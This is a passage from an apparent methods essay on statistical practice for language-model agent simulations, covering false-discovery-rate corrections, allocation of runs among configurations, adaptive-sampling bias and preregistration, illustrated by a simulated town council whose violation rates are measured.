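| 6 | never | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | never | 8 | 42 | 36 |
| 4 | never | 43 | never | never |
| *Average number found of model A's 12* | 2.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

When the tests are independent and the number of runs is fixed, Benjamini–Hochberg is a better choice than e-BH. More generally, *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH often has a false discovery rate (FDR) far below its target, so it misses discoveries. This weakness comes from the e-values used, since every procedure that controls the FDR is equivalent to e-BH with suitable e-values, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025).

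e-BH is attractive mainly because it lets the researcher stop each configuration at a different time. But Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, found that extra runs of one configuration can undo discoveries in others. Suppose two configurations have 7 violations each, giving each a stake of 2,007, and no other configuration comes close. Both pass, because 2 × 2,007 is more than 2,400. If the researcher then gives one of them ten more runs, all clean, its stake falls to 856 and neither passes, even though the other configuration's results have not changed.

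It is simpler to write down a stopping rule for each configuration and keep to it than to use the highest stake that each configuration ever reached. Using these peaks is valid if the stakes are independent, but Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed a dependent example in which it pushed the FDR to about 1.08 times the target. Shrinking each peak first, for instance to its square root minus 1, restores the guarantee, but a lone discovery among 120 would then need a peak of about 5.8 million. That seems a very strict requirement for avoiding such a small excess, and in their simulation of 200 dependent tests the unadjusted peaks kept the FDR within the target.

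### Agents that invent their own hypotheses

The 120 configurations discussed so far were fixed in advance. Increasingly, a language model chooses what to test. It proposes a behaviour that another model might show, tests for it and uses the results to decide what to try next. In the Google DeepMind study *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such agents report patterns that do not exist, and developed a method called DISCO to control that rate.

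Ordinary e-BH needs an upper limit on the number of hypotheses before the search starts. If the researcher allows for 1,000 and the agent tests only 100, every threshold is ten times as high as it had to be. Simply using 100 afterwards is not automatically valid, because the agent may have stopped proposing new ideas when it saw that the existing ones looked good. DISCO restricts the search so that the actual number can be used:

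1. **Propose.** The agent picks a hypothesis, either a new one or one that it has tested before.
2. **Query.** The program sends a batch of relevant prompts to the target model.
3. **Update.** A statistical test turns the answers into a p-value p, and the program multiplies the hypothesis's stake by κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5 and a p-value of 0.5 cuts it to 0.71.
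4. **Freeze.** The agent may not test a hypothesis again once its stake reaches a ceiling (50 in the main experiments) or it has had a maximum number of batches (3).
5. **Select.** When the query budget runs out, the program applies e-BH to all the hypotheses tested, using their actual number.

The proof needs four assumptions. The freezing limits must be fixed beforehand. The agent may see only a coarse category for each stake, such as "below the ceiling", and none of the target model's answers when choosing what to test next. The distribution of the p-values under the null hypothesis must be known. Each answer must depend only on its own prompt, not on earlier queries.

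Under these conditions,

FDR ≤ αA + K̄H.

A is the largest expected stake, over the permitted numbers of batches, of a false hypothesis that stays below the ceiling. H is the probability that a false hypothesis ever reaches the ceiling, and K̄ is an upper limit on the number of hypotheses. For a target of 5%, typical settings gave bounds from 4.6% to 11%. If the bound is above the target, the researcher can lower α. A second version of the guarantee uses what happened in the particular search. It is often tighter but has a chance of not applying, which averaged about 3% in the experiments.

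Madras and colleagues tried the method on five tasks. In one, the agent looked for dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In another, it looked for situations in which an image generator draws too many right-handed people. These tasks have no known correct answers, so the researchers retested every reported pattern on 100 new queries and estimated the FDR from the results.

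Agents that relied on their own judgement had FDRs of roughly 0.4 to 0.95, so at best about four in ten of the patterns they reported were false. The team then gave each agent half its budget for searching, used the other half to test the results on fresh queries, and applied e-BH. This brought the FDR close to the target of 0.1 but lost 36% of the true discoveries. DISCO also met the target and found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee.

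These are text and image tasks, not social simulations, and each query takes little time. In the town council simulation, each query would be a full run, so a batch of 30 would take one to two and a half hours. Restricting what the agent sees would also be a bigger handicap, because researchers usually get their next idea from reading the traces. A variant of DISCO lets the agent see everything but gives a weaker guarantee.

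### Corrections with little data

Strict thresholds require very small p-values, which some methods cannot produce. When a researcher estimates a p-value by comparing the real result with m random draws from the null distribution, the usual estimate is (k + 1)/(m + 1), where k is the number of draws at least as extreme as the real result, so the estimate can never be below 1/(m + 1). With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which is too large for a lone discovery among 120 tests; such a discovery requires at least 2,399 shuffles.

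Shuffling labels takes very little compute, so researchers can run more shuffles when they have too few. Having too few draws is a serious problem when each draw is itself a simulation, as when a researcher tests whether a council is unusual compared with neutral councils. Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces*, cite guidelines that suggest about 10,000 draws for each of 1,000 hypotheses. They argue that it is a mistake to treat a rough estimate as the exact p-value. Their method uses the count k directly and averages over all the p-values that could have produced it.

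A sweep also tends to produce many more tests when the researcher compares configurations with one another. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the example of 8 models and 5 prompts, whose 40 combinations allow 780 pairwise comparisons. The town council's 120 configurations allow 7,140. The Bonferroni correction is needlessly strict here.

Shaffer's procedure uses the fact that pairwise comparisons constrain one another. If A and B have different rates, C's rate cannot equal both. Once the researcher has rejected one of the three equalities, at most one of the other two can be true, so the next threshold is 0.05 instead of Holm's 0.025.

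Comparisons are also correlated when every condition faces the same test questions. The Romano–Wolf procedure resamples the data to estimate how strongly the results are correlated and sets its thresholds accordingly. In simulations with fewer than 100 observations per condition, Arawjo found that both procedures worked well, but he recommends Romano–Wolf only for 30 or more observations. His software package, evalstats, chooses between methods automatically and does not compute any statistics for fewer than 15. Romano–Wolf would be less useful for the town council than for a benchmark, because the council's configurations do not share test questions.

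### Sampling strategies in statistical model checking

Computer scientists face the same problem with systems that involve chance but also leave some decisions open, such as when to save a satellite's battery. A strategy fixes all of these decisions, much as a configuration fixes the prompt wording. There are far too many strategies to try them all, so a program samples some at random, simulates each one and reports the best.

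In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) sampled up to thousands of strategies for problems with several goals. They divided the error allowance among the strategies so that all the confidence intervals would be correct at once. For independent simulations, they could have used the Šidák correction, which solves 1 − (1 − a)^m = α exactly, but they considered the gain too small. For 120 tests, it raises the threshold from 0.000417 to 0.000427, and a town-council configuration with 6 violations would still not meet it.

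A method for open-ended searches would also work for a researcher who keeps adding configurations. Each new batch of configurations gets a fixed fraction f of the remaining error allowance. With f = 0.5 and a total allowance of 5%, the batches get 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, however many batches follow, but findings in late batches need much stronger evidence.

When the budget is limited, D'Argenio and colleagues use one set of simulations to shortlist strategies and a new set to evaluate them, which avoids the winner's curse. They can then guarantee that the best strategy is at least as good as the reported result, but they cannot rule out a strategy better than the one they found, for the same reason that a sweep cannot rule out a worse prompt.

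### Objections to correcting

A null hypothesis of exactly zero violations is uninteresting because one correctly judged violation disproves it, however many configurations the researcher tried. This partly supports critics of significance testing, who often complain that the null hypothesis is false to begin with, so no discovery can be false. Testing against a limit such as 2% is more meaningful, but a large sample can still detect a difference that few people would care about. With 100,000 runs per configuration, a true rate of 2.2% would usually test as significantly above 2%, even after a Bonferroni correction. Researchers should therefore set the limit at a rate that would change somebody's decision, and report an interval with every discovery.

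A more serious worry is that strict correction hides dangerous failures. Controlling FWER or FDR limits false alarms but not missed problems. In the town council example, a configuration with 4 violations in 50 runs is not significant after any of the corrections unless many others do as badly, yet its true violation rate could be as high as 19%. Dismissing it as "not significant" would be a bad mistake. Following up false leads takes few extra runs. If all the true rates are 2%, the uncorrected threshold produces about two false leads, and giving each another 50 runs adds 100 runs to a sweep of 6,000. A sensible approach is to investigate every configuration that passes the uncorrected threshold, but make claims only about those that also pass the corrected one.

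The researcher can also give more weight to the configurations where a failure would matter most. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the e-BH proof needs only the expected e-values of the true null hypotheses to add up to at most K. The researcher may therefore multiply the e-values by weights chosen in advance, provided the weights add up to K. Suppose the 12 configurations with the bare wording and a pressure scenario get a weight of 5, and the other 108 get about 0.56. A lone discovery among the 12 then needs a stake of 480, which takes 7 violations instead of 8. A lone discovery among the other 108 needs a stake of 4,320, but this still takes 8 violations because they come in whole numbers, so the weighting does not reduce sensitivity there.

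Controlling false discoveries does not help find failures that never appear in the data. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a system that compares a model before and after a change and controls the false discovery rate of the differences it reports. The system examines typical outputs, so it can miss failures that are rare or that occur only under deliberate attack.

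Other statisticians would replace the separate tests with a hierarchical model, which estimates all the rates together and assumes that they come from a common distribution. The model can give each configuration a local false discovery rate, which is the probability that its null hypothesis is true given the data. If the researcher knew that 12 of the 120 configurations had a violation rate of 10% and the rest had a rate of 1%, a configuration with 4 violations would have a 93% chance of being one of the 12, so its local false discovery rate would be 7%. The same configuration would need 7 violations to be significant under the Bonferroni correction.

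That is a big improvement, and it answers the question most readers have. But it depends on the assumed distribution, which the researcher must estimate from the same noisy counts. If only one configuration had a rate of 10% and the other 119 had 2%, a configuration with 4 violations would have only a 9% chance of being the one with the higher rate. A hierarchical model also pulls unusual results towards the average, so it may understate the rate of the one strange configuration that the sweep was meant to find.

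Perets and Mannor offer a compromise for similar hypotheses, such as two scenarios with the same prompt wording. They estimate how likely a true effect is in each neighbourhood of similar hypotheses. One rule uses this estimate to choose which hypotheses to consider, but not in the final decision about them. It controls the FDR even if the researcher has misjudged which hypotheses are similar. The other rule also uses the neighbourhood in the final decision. It finds more effects when the similarities are right, but its FDR can exceed the target by an amount that the researcher has to estimate.

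## Dividing a fixed number of runs among configurations

So far, the researcher has given each of the 120 town-council configurations 50 runs. With the same 6,000 runs, the researcher could instead give 12 configurations 500 runs each, or give most of the runs to the few configurations that look worst. The best division depends on the question the researcher wants to answer.

| Question | Where the runs should go |
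|---|---|
| What is the average violation rate over many possible configurations? | To as many configurations as possible, with few runs each |
| Which configuration is the worst? | Increasingly to those with the highest measured rates |
| Which configurations exceed 2%? | Mostly to those close to 2% |
| Are all the configurations below 2%? | To every configuration, with many runs each |

### Breadth against depth

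Suppose the researcher draws k configurations at random from a large population and runs each one n times. The variance of the average measured rate is

t²/k + v/(kn).

Here t is the standard deviation of the true rates between configurations, and v is the average variance of a single run's 0-or-1 score within a configuration. Because the total number of runs, kn, is fixed, the second term is also fixed, and only adding configurations can reduce the first.

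If the true rates average 5% with a standard deviation of 5 points, t² is 0.0025 and v is 0.045. For 6,000 runs, the formula gives:

| Configurations | Runs of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 500 | 1.47 points |
| 120 | 50 | 0.53 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.34 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.28 |

If the researcher cares only about the 120 configurations in the sweep, the first term disappears and the standard error is 0.27 points. The formula assumes that the configurations are independent draws, but the town council simulation reuses five wordings across its 120 configurations. They therefore provide less information about other wordings than 120 configurations with a different wording each would.

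New configurations also take work to write and check. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of runs per item when each new item has a set-up cost. If setting up a configuration costs as much as c runs, the best number is

n = √(c × v/t²).

In this example v/t² is 18, so if setting up a configuration takes the equivalent of 10 runs, the best choice is 13 runs per configuration. Fifty runs per configuration would be best only if setting one up took the equivalent of about 139 runs.

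Zhou and colleagues had 16 language models attempt 99 programming problems five times each under two prompts. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, because about 80% of the problems had the same outcome all five times. Whether a rare violation occurs varies much more from run to run. With 120 configurations and the variances above, unlimited repetition would make the interval 77% narrower than it would be with one run of each configuration.

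The best evidence from AI agents also favours breadth. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared two ways for an agent to search the web before answering a question. They divided about 34 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in three ways:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
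| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

Covering more questions gave the most precise comparison. The advantage was less certain when measured by cost, because more questions required more paid searches, and the comparison with five answers per search was inconclusive.

Some repetition is still necessary to learn how much runs of the same configuration vary. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore sets aside some runs for repeats, and chooses all the runs before seeing any outcomes. Zhou and colleagues found two or three runs enough on programming problems. Two worked less well for Ning and colleagues, whose estimate of the share of variance due to searches rose from 16.5% to 55% when they increased the number of searches per question from two to five.

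Messing found that, on a fixed set of exam questions, sampling more questions stopped reducing the error once all of them had been included. Using the remaining calls for other prompt wordings helped cut the error roughly in half.

### The rule of three

An average can hide a bad configuration. If a configuration has a true rate p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 50 clean runs, the rate could still be about 6%. (The limit of 7.1% given earlier for the same result is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval.)

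If all 6,000 runs were clean, the researcher could say with 95% confidence that the average rate over the 120 configurations was at most 0.05%. But any one configuration could still have a rate of 6%.

Showing that one configuration's rate is below 2% takes 149 clean runs, so showing it for all 120 would take 17,880. The claim that all 120 rates are below 2% needs no correction for multiple testing. If any configuration has a rate of 2% or more, it has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, so the chance that all 120 pass is also at most 5%.

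A single violation in any configuration defeats the claim. If councillors conceal payments in 0.1% of runs, 17,880 runs will contain about 18 violations. A looser test allows up to 3 violations per configuration but needs 386 runs of each, or 46,320 in total. At a true rate of 0.1%, all 120 configurations would then pass about 92% of the time. The runs would take roughly 1,500 to 3,900 hours of computing, nearly eight times as long as the original sweep. Dividing the runs differently can't save much of this time, because every configuration needs enough runs to pass.

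### Multi-armed bandits

Finding the worst configuration leaves more room to save runs. Computer scientists study such problems as multi-armed bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different unknown rates and wants to play the best one, but has to try the others to find out which one that is. In a sweep, each configuration is an arm, each run is a pull, and a violation is a payout.

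Unlike the gambler, who collects payouts along the way, the researcher only needs the right answer at the end. Looking for the arm with the highest rate is called best-arm identification. The researcher can fix the number of runs and minimise the chance of a wrong answer, or fix that chance and minimise the number of runs.

Successive halving is a simple method in which the researcher divides the runs equally among several rounds and, after each round, drops the half of the configurations with the lowest observed rates. Going from 120 configurations to one takes seven rounds of about 857 runs, so each configuration gets only 7 runs in the first round. Suppose one configuration has a violation rate of 10% and the other 119 have a rate of 1%. The 10% configuration has a 48% chance of showing no violation in its 7 runs. It is then tied with more than 100 others, and the researcher has to choose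 among them at random. Overall, it has about a 26% chance of being dropped in the first round.

More refined methods also account for uncertainty and cost. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) gives each configuration a score called a Gittins index, which is how good the best alternative would have to be before further testing of that configuration stopped being worthwhile. The index is higher for configurations that look promising, have uncertain results or cost little to test. The method always tests the configuration with the highest index, and stops when that configuration has already been tested on every question.

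Xie and colleagues tested this on stored answers to four benchmarks. The school mathematics benchmark, for example, had 122 configurations and 1,000 questions. The program often found a configuration almost as good as the best using 1% to 2% of the answers needed to test every configuration on every question. For the mathematics benchmark, 1% is 1,220 answers, or an average of ten per configuration.

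In *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits*, Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for configurations that no other configuration beats on both accuracy and speed. They had 108 configurations for mathematics and 132 for questions about everyday physics, but many were tied or nearly tied, so they used 14 for this test. At the largest budget, their method returned the wrong set 0.4% of the time in mathematics, compared with 2.6% for equal allocation. In physics, the error rates were 14.8% and 27.0%. At the smallest budgets, equal allocation was competitive because it does not use noisy early results to decide where to spend the remaining runs.

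### Finding every configuration above a limit

Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare best-arm identification to a contest and threshold-finding to an exam. In an exam, any number of candidates can pass. Their algorithm gives each configuration the score

√(runs so far) × (distance of the measured rate from the limit + ε)

and gives the next run to the configuration with the lowest score. The constant ε sets how close to the limit a mistake stops mattering. Here are four configurations after 50 runs each, with a limit of 2% and an ε of 1 percentage point:

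| Configuration | Violations | Distance from 2%, plus ε | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 (0%) | 3 points | 21.2 |
| X | 1 (2%) | 1 | 7.1 |
| Y | 4 (8%) | 7 | 49.5 |
| Z | 7 (14%) | 13 | 91.9 |

X gets the next run because it is the hardest to classify. If X keeps producing clean runs, its measured rate falls away from 2% and its score rises. After 57 more clean runs, its score passes W's, and W gets the next run. Y and Z get no more runs until the scores of both W and X exceed 49.5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm lists every configuration with a measured rate of at least 2%.

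Locatelli and colleagues proved that, for large budgets, no method can do much better in general. The rule is designed to give each configuration a number of runs proportional to 1/distance². In model A's sweep, a configuration with a 1% rate is one point from the limit and one with a 10% rate is eight points away, so the first should get about 64 times as many runs. This is sensible if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but it wastes runs if the researcher mainly wants to find the bad configurations.

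Rare violations also cause difficulty because the published algorithm starts with a single run of each configuration. A configuration with a violation in that run has a measured rate of 100% and a score of 99, while one without a violation has a score of 3. With a budget of 6,000 runs, the configuration with the violation would never get a second run and would end up on the list whatever its true rate. A researcher using this method should start with a few dozen runs of each configuration and still test the final list for false discoveries.

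Locatelli and colleagues minimise the chance of misclassifying even one arm. Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, instead minimise the expected number of misclassified arms, which suits a long list better because the list is still useful with one wrong entry.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, developed a Bayesian method for counting the prompts on which a system succeeds more often than a chosen threshold. The program keeps a probability distribution for each prompt's success rate. Its "greedy" version always picks the prompt whose next answer should most reduce the uncertainty about the count. They tested it on two sets of agent tasks and two sets of ordinary prompts:

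| Test | Prompts or tasks | Saving compared with equal allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld) | 15 | 43–44% on average for the two agent tests |
| Web research questions (GAIA) | 27 | |
| Comparing two chatbots (MT-Bench) | 80 | More than 50% |
| Refusing harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 100 | None at a 95% threshold |

The last result is the most relevant to the town council. The model refused most harmful requests more than 95% of the time, so the program had to keep testing nearly all of them to make sure. The saving was 54% to 84% with thresholds of 80% or lower. A 2% limit on violations is like the 95% threshold, because most configurations are close to the limit.

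### Allocation by variance

A researcher who wants a good estimate for every configuration should give more runs to those whose results vary more. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, always choose the item with the largest value of

variance / number of measurements so far,

which makes the number of measurements proportional to the variance. In model A's sweep, this gives about 251 runs to each configuration with a rate of 10% and 28 to each with a rate of 1%. The largest standard error falls from 4.2 points to 1.9.

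The variances are unknown at first, so Saha and colleagues measure every item about 20 times and then use cautious upper estimates of the variances. They tested this on 1,000 chatbot answers, which two language models rated for qualities such as helpfulness. The method's largest error after 50,000 ratings was similar to that of equal allocation after 100,000, and was smaller in four of the eight combinations of model and quality. But when they chose one setting badly, the method did no better than equal allocation at 50,000 ratings.

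This method would need a change before using it on rare violations. If a configuration has no violations in its first 20 runs, its estimated variance is zero. The upper estimate is a constant multiple of that variance, so it is also zero, and the configuration would never get another run. This would happen to 12% of configurations with a true violation rate of 10%. An upper estimate based on the rule of three would avoid the problem.

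### Combining cheap judge scores with human checks

Human reading time can also be scarce. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) score every output with a language-model judge and have people check only some. They prove that if the judge's bias may differ between configurations, its scores alone can't reliably identify the best configuration, however many outputs it scores. Two situations with different best configurations can then produce identical scores.

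Checking only the suspicious outputs introduces its own bias. Giving every output a known chance of being checked and weighting each correction by 1/chance removes this bias. In the earlier town-council example, the judge flags about 402 of the 6,000 traces and misses 12 violations. If a person reads every flagged trace and a random tenth of the others, they confirm 108 violations and find an average of 1.2 of the missed ones. Each missed violation they find counts as 10, so the estimated total averages 120, the true number.

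Ao and colleagues tested selective checking on 385 customer messages to a bank, which four configurations sorted by topic. Choosing a configuration within one point of the best took 222 human labels with random checking and 24 with their adaptive method. Most of the saving came from skipping the 338 messages on which all four configurations agreed. One label could also score all four answers, whereas a person has to read every simulation trace separately. For that case, Ao and colleagues have a method whose intervals stay valid however the program chooses what to check. But in a test with four configurations, none of 1,000 simulated searches had reached a decision after 2,000 rounds.

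### Why adaptive allocation biases averages

Suppose two configurations both have a true violation rate of 10%. The researcher runs each one once, then gives a third run to the configuration with more violations, or to the first configuration if they are tied. The second configuration gets another run only if its first run had a violation and the other's did not. That extra run often lowers its measured rate, but no extra run can raise the rate after a clean first run. The second configuration's measured rate therefore averages 5.95% instead of 10%.

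*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives this example and proves the general result that when a method favours arms that have done well so far, the ordinary average for each arm tends to be too low. An arm that starts high by chance gets more runs, which pull its average back towards the truth, while an arm that starts low gets fewer runs, so its average stays too low. A safety researcher's search for the worst configuration therefore tends to understate the violation rates.

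The winner's curse biases the reported configuration's rate upward, which opposes the downward bias from adaptive allocation. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that the net bias can be positive. Threshold-finding stops running configurations whose rates look far from the limit, so it tends to overestimate those above the limit and underestimate those below it.

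Ordinary confidence intervals can fail here. Confidence sequences remain valid, although covering all 120 configurations at once still requires a correction for multiple testing. Bayesian probabilities also remain valid if the prior is right. The simplest solution is to estimate the rate from fresh runs whose number does not depend on their own results.

### Equal allocation and two-stage designs

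With equal allocation, all the runs can proceed in parallel, and ordinary confidence intervals are valid for any configuration chosen in advance. A configuration that shows no problem in its early runs still gets as many runs as the others, so a problem can still appear later. The researcher can also reuse the data to change the limit from 2% to 5% or to calculate an average.

When a program allocates runs separately for two models, part of the measured difference can come from the allocation. Kher and colleagues avoid this by always running both models on the same prompt. In their simulation with very few runs, this adaptive method identified the better model 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal allocation.

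The evidence for adaptive methods comes mostly from benchmark questions, ratings and customer messages, where getting another answer takes little time. Of the studies above, only those by Ning and colleagues and Kher and colleagues tested agents, and those agents worked alone. None of the studies allocated runs among simulated societies.

A two-stage design gets much of the benefit of adaptive allocation with few of the complications. The researcher could run each of the 120 configurations 25 times, keep those with at least 2 violations, and divide the other 3,000 runs equally among them. The final test and estimate use only these new runs, so the Bonferroni correction has to cover only the configurations that reached the second stage.

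In model A's sweep, about 12 configurations would reach the second stage, including 8 or 9 of the 12 whose true rate is 10%. Each would get roughly 260 fresh runs, almost certainly enough to show that a rate of 10% is above 2%. When every configuration got 50 runs, an average of 2.8 of the 12 configurations with a 10% rate were detected using Bonferroni and 5.6 using Benjamini–Hochberg. If every configuration had a true rate of 2%, the chance of any false discovery would still be at most 5%.

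The exact split matters fairly little. Screening with 10 runs and keeping every configuration with a violation finds about 8 of the 12, as does screening with 40 runs and requiring three violations.

The first stage misses three or four bad configurations, and the researcher can't call the configurations it drops safe, because one that completes 25 runs without a violation could still have a violation rate of 11%.

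## Committing to the sweep in advance and confirming on fresh runs

A two-stage design protects readers only if the researcher fixed its rules beforehand. Readers can't tell this from the paper alone, because a researcher who chose the cut-off after seeing the screening results could write the same paper. In a preregistration, the researcher puts the hypotheses, configurations and analysis in a public, time-stamped record before starting the confirmatory runs. Readers can then compare the paper with the record and treat any unplanned analysis as exploratory.

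Medical researchers have registered clinical trials on a public American site since 2000. Psychologists adopted the practice after a large project in 2015 repeated published experiments. Vaccaro recounts that 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did.

The evidence that registration helps is mixed. Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, and cites three comparisons. One of them, *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023), matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often calculated the sample size they needed, but they did not have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. Unlike earlier comparisons, this one excluded registered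 reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the data exist.

*Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized economics experiments published in 15 leading journals. Registration alone made no detectable difference to p-hacking or publication bias, often because the entry was too vague to rule anything out. Registration with a detailed analysis plan was associated with less of both. The comparison is observational, so careful researchers may simply write more detailed plans, but a vague plan leaves researchers free to change their analysis.

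### A model that is always available

If a study with human subjects is registered before recruitment, the registration date is good evidence that nobody had seen the results, because the data did not yet exist. The date is weaker evidence for a language-model simulation, which a researcher can run at any time. For example, a researcher can run one town-council configuration 50 times in two to four hours, look at the results and register a hypothesis that fits them the same day.

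The harm from a secret sweep before registration depends on whether the researcher reuses the early runs. Suppose every configuration has a true violation rate of 2%, and the sweep finds one with 4 violations in 50 runs. If the researcher registers that configuration and presents the old runs as new, the p-value of 0.018 is still misleading. If the researcher does 50 new runs instead, the chance of 4 or more violations is again 1.8%, so the secret sweep gives no advantage. A researcher who privately repeated the 50 new runs would need about 39 batches, or 65 to 160 hours of computing, for an even chance of getting a batch with 4 or more violations. But if the researcher searched for the one wording that really does produce violations, new runs do not undo that selection.

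Researchers who work with existing datasets, such as long-running health surveys, have a similar problem. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* recommends that every co-author declare any earlier access to the data, ideally with a log from whoever controls the data. *Reducing bias in secondary data analysis* proposes a stricter procedure, in which the organization that holds the data releases only part of the dataset at first and releases the rest after the researcher registers a finished analysis script.

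A company that hosts a model could supply similar logs, but these could miss runs made from a second account. If researchers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no outside party logs the runs. Scenarios and prompt wordings are easier to withhold from researchers than the model is, because a colleague can write them and keep them private.

### What the registration has to contain

Vaccaro wrote a registration template for experiments with AI agents. It covers the following:

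| Part | What the researcher records in advance |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and access date, or the exact file and numerical precision of an open-weight model; sampling settings; limits on tokens, time and retries |
| Prompts | The full text of every system message, instruction and example |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the researcher tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses |
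| Analysis | Which analyses are confirmatory, the main outcome, the test and the decision rule |
| Judge | The judge's version and prompt, and what happens when judges disagree or refuse to answer |
| Exclusions | What happens to malformed, refused or filtered outputs |
| Robustness checks | Every variant to be tested and the rule for combining the results |
| Staged designs | The rules by which early results will change later stages |
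| Sharing | Where the raw outputs and code will appear |
| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun |

For a simulated society, the prompts fixed in advance have to include the game master's instructions and the agents' memories as well as the councillors' instructions. The researcher also has to decide whether to drop crashed runs before seeing the count, because either choice is defensible and the choice can change whether a result is significant. For example, three violations in 50 runs have a p-value of about 0.08. If nine of the clean runs crashed before the last step and the researcher drops them, three violations in 41 runs have a p-value of 0.049.

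The registration includes the access date because a model's behaviour can change under the same version name. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), which repeated a study of moral dilemmas, reports shifts of more than 10 percentage points within days on a fixed model version. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) raises the possibility that performance also depends on the time of day, so the researcher can also register the dates and times of the runs.

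Under the staged option, a plan can depend on results if the researcher sets the rule before seeing them. In Vaccaro's example, the researcher commits to adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%, and to using harder questions if it exceeds 90%. Screening 120 configurations and retesting the worst ones is the same kind of plan.

Vaccaro's most useful proposal is to register the whole sweep. The researcher lists every model, wording and parameter range, commits to a rule for combining the results, and reports all of the results. The rule can be a specification curve, a pooled estimate from a hierarchical model or a worst-case summary. Vaccaro points out that a study that commits to three models and reports all three gives much stronger evidence than one that tries six and reports the three that "worked".

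Registering the rule for combining results is as important as registering the list of configurations. In the earlier comparison of models A and B, model A came out ahead in three of the six correct summaries and model B in the other three. A researcher who registers the 120 configurations but not the summary can therefore still pick the winner after seeing the results. The plan also has to name a correction for multiple testing.

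### Objections to registration

#### Experiments that cost a dollar

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) argued that registries work because experiments have a high fixed cost. He could not see what registration would add when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, and he proposed that anyone should be able to rerun the study at the push of a button.

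Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can try one setup after another until something works. She compares this with literature reviews, which reanalyse published studies at almost no cost but still have widely accepted registries.

*Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) presents a formal model of a researcher who can keep running private experiments until one gives a publishable result. In the model, preregistration makes a difference only when experiments are cheap, because a researcher facing expensive experiments stops after one failure anyway.

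In the same model, registration can also lower the value of published results, because it allows the researcher only one experiment and some researchers respond to a failure by faking the result. In one numerical example, a claim has an even chance of being true and each experiment is right 80% of the time. Without registration, the researcher tries up to four experiments and then honestly gives up, because after four failures the claim seems very unlikely to be true. With registration, the researcher has seen only one failure, still gives the claim a 20% chance, and finds faking worthwhile. The average value of the published result, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as −1, falls from 0.204 to zero.

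Public code makes faking harder because others can rerun the experiment, so Horton's push-button reproduction is a good addition to registration. His objection to registration still fails, and it applies poorly to simulated societies anyway because the town-council sweep takes 200 to 500 hours.

#### Registration after secret piloting

A researcher could try many versions and register only the one that worked. To address this, Vaccaro proposes that researchers report their pilot history. Dishonest researchers can lie about that history, but a public record makes lying riskier.

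This reply works for honest researchers, who might otherwise forget to mention fifteen earlier wordings, but it does little to stop dishonest ones, because nobody can see their private runs. Requiring new runs after registration removes most of the benefit of secretly searching for a lucky result, as the calculation above shows. It cannot show whether the researcher searched for an unusual wording, which requires testing wordings the researcher did not choose.

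#### The loss of surprise findings

Strict plans might discourage unplanned exploration, which has led to some important findings about language models. Vaccaro rightly replies that researchers can still report surprises if they label them as exploratory and test them in a second study. If someone reading the traces notices councillors paying contractors through relatives, the researcher can report it at once, but a claim about how often it happens has to wait for new runs.

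#### The arbitrariness of one specification

Any single registered configuration is only one of thousands that could have been registered. Registering the whole set only partly solves this problem, because the choice of five wordings from all possible ones is still arbitrary.

Researchers can instead make a narrow claim. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) recommends that those who have tested one prompt begin the claim with "Under this exact wording". Such a claim isn't arbitrary, but few people will care about it unless they use that wording.

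#### Open code as a substitute

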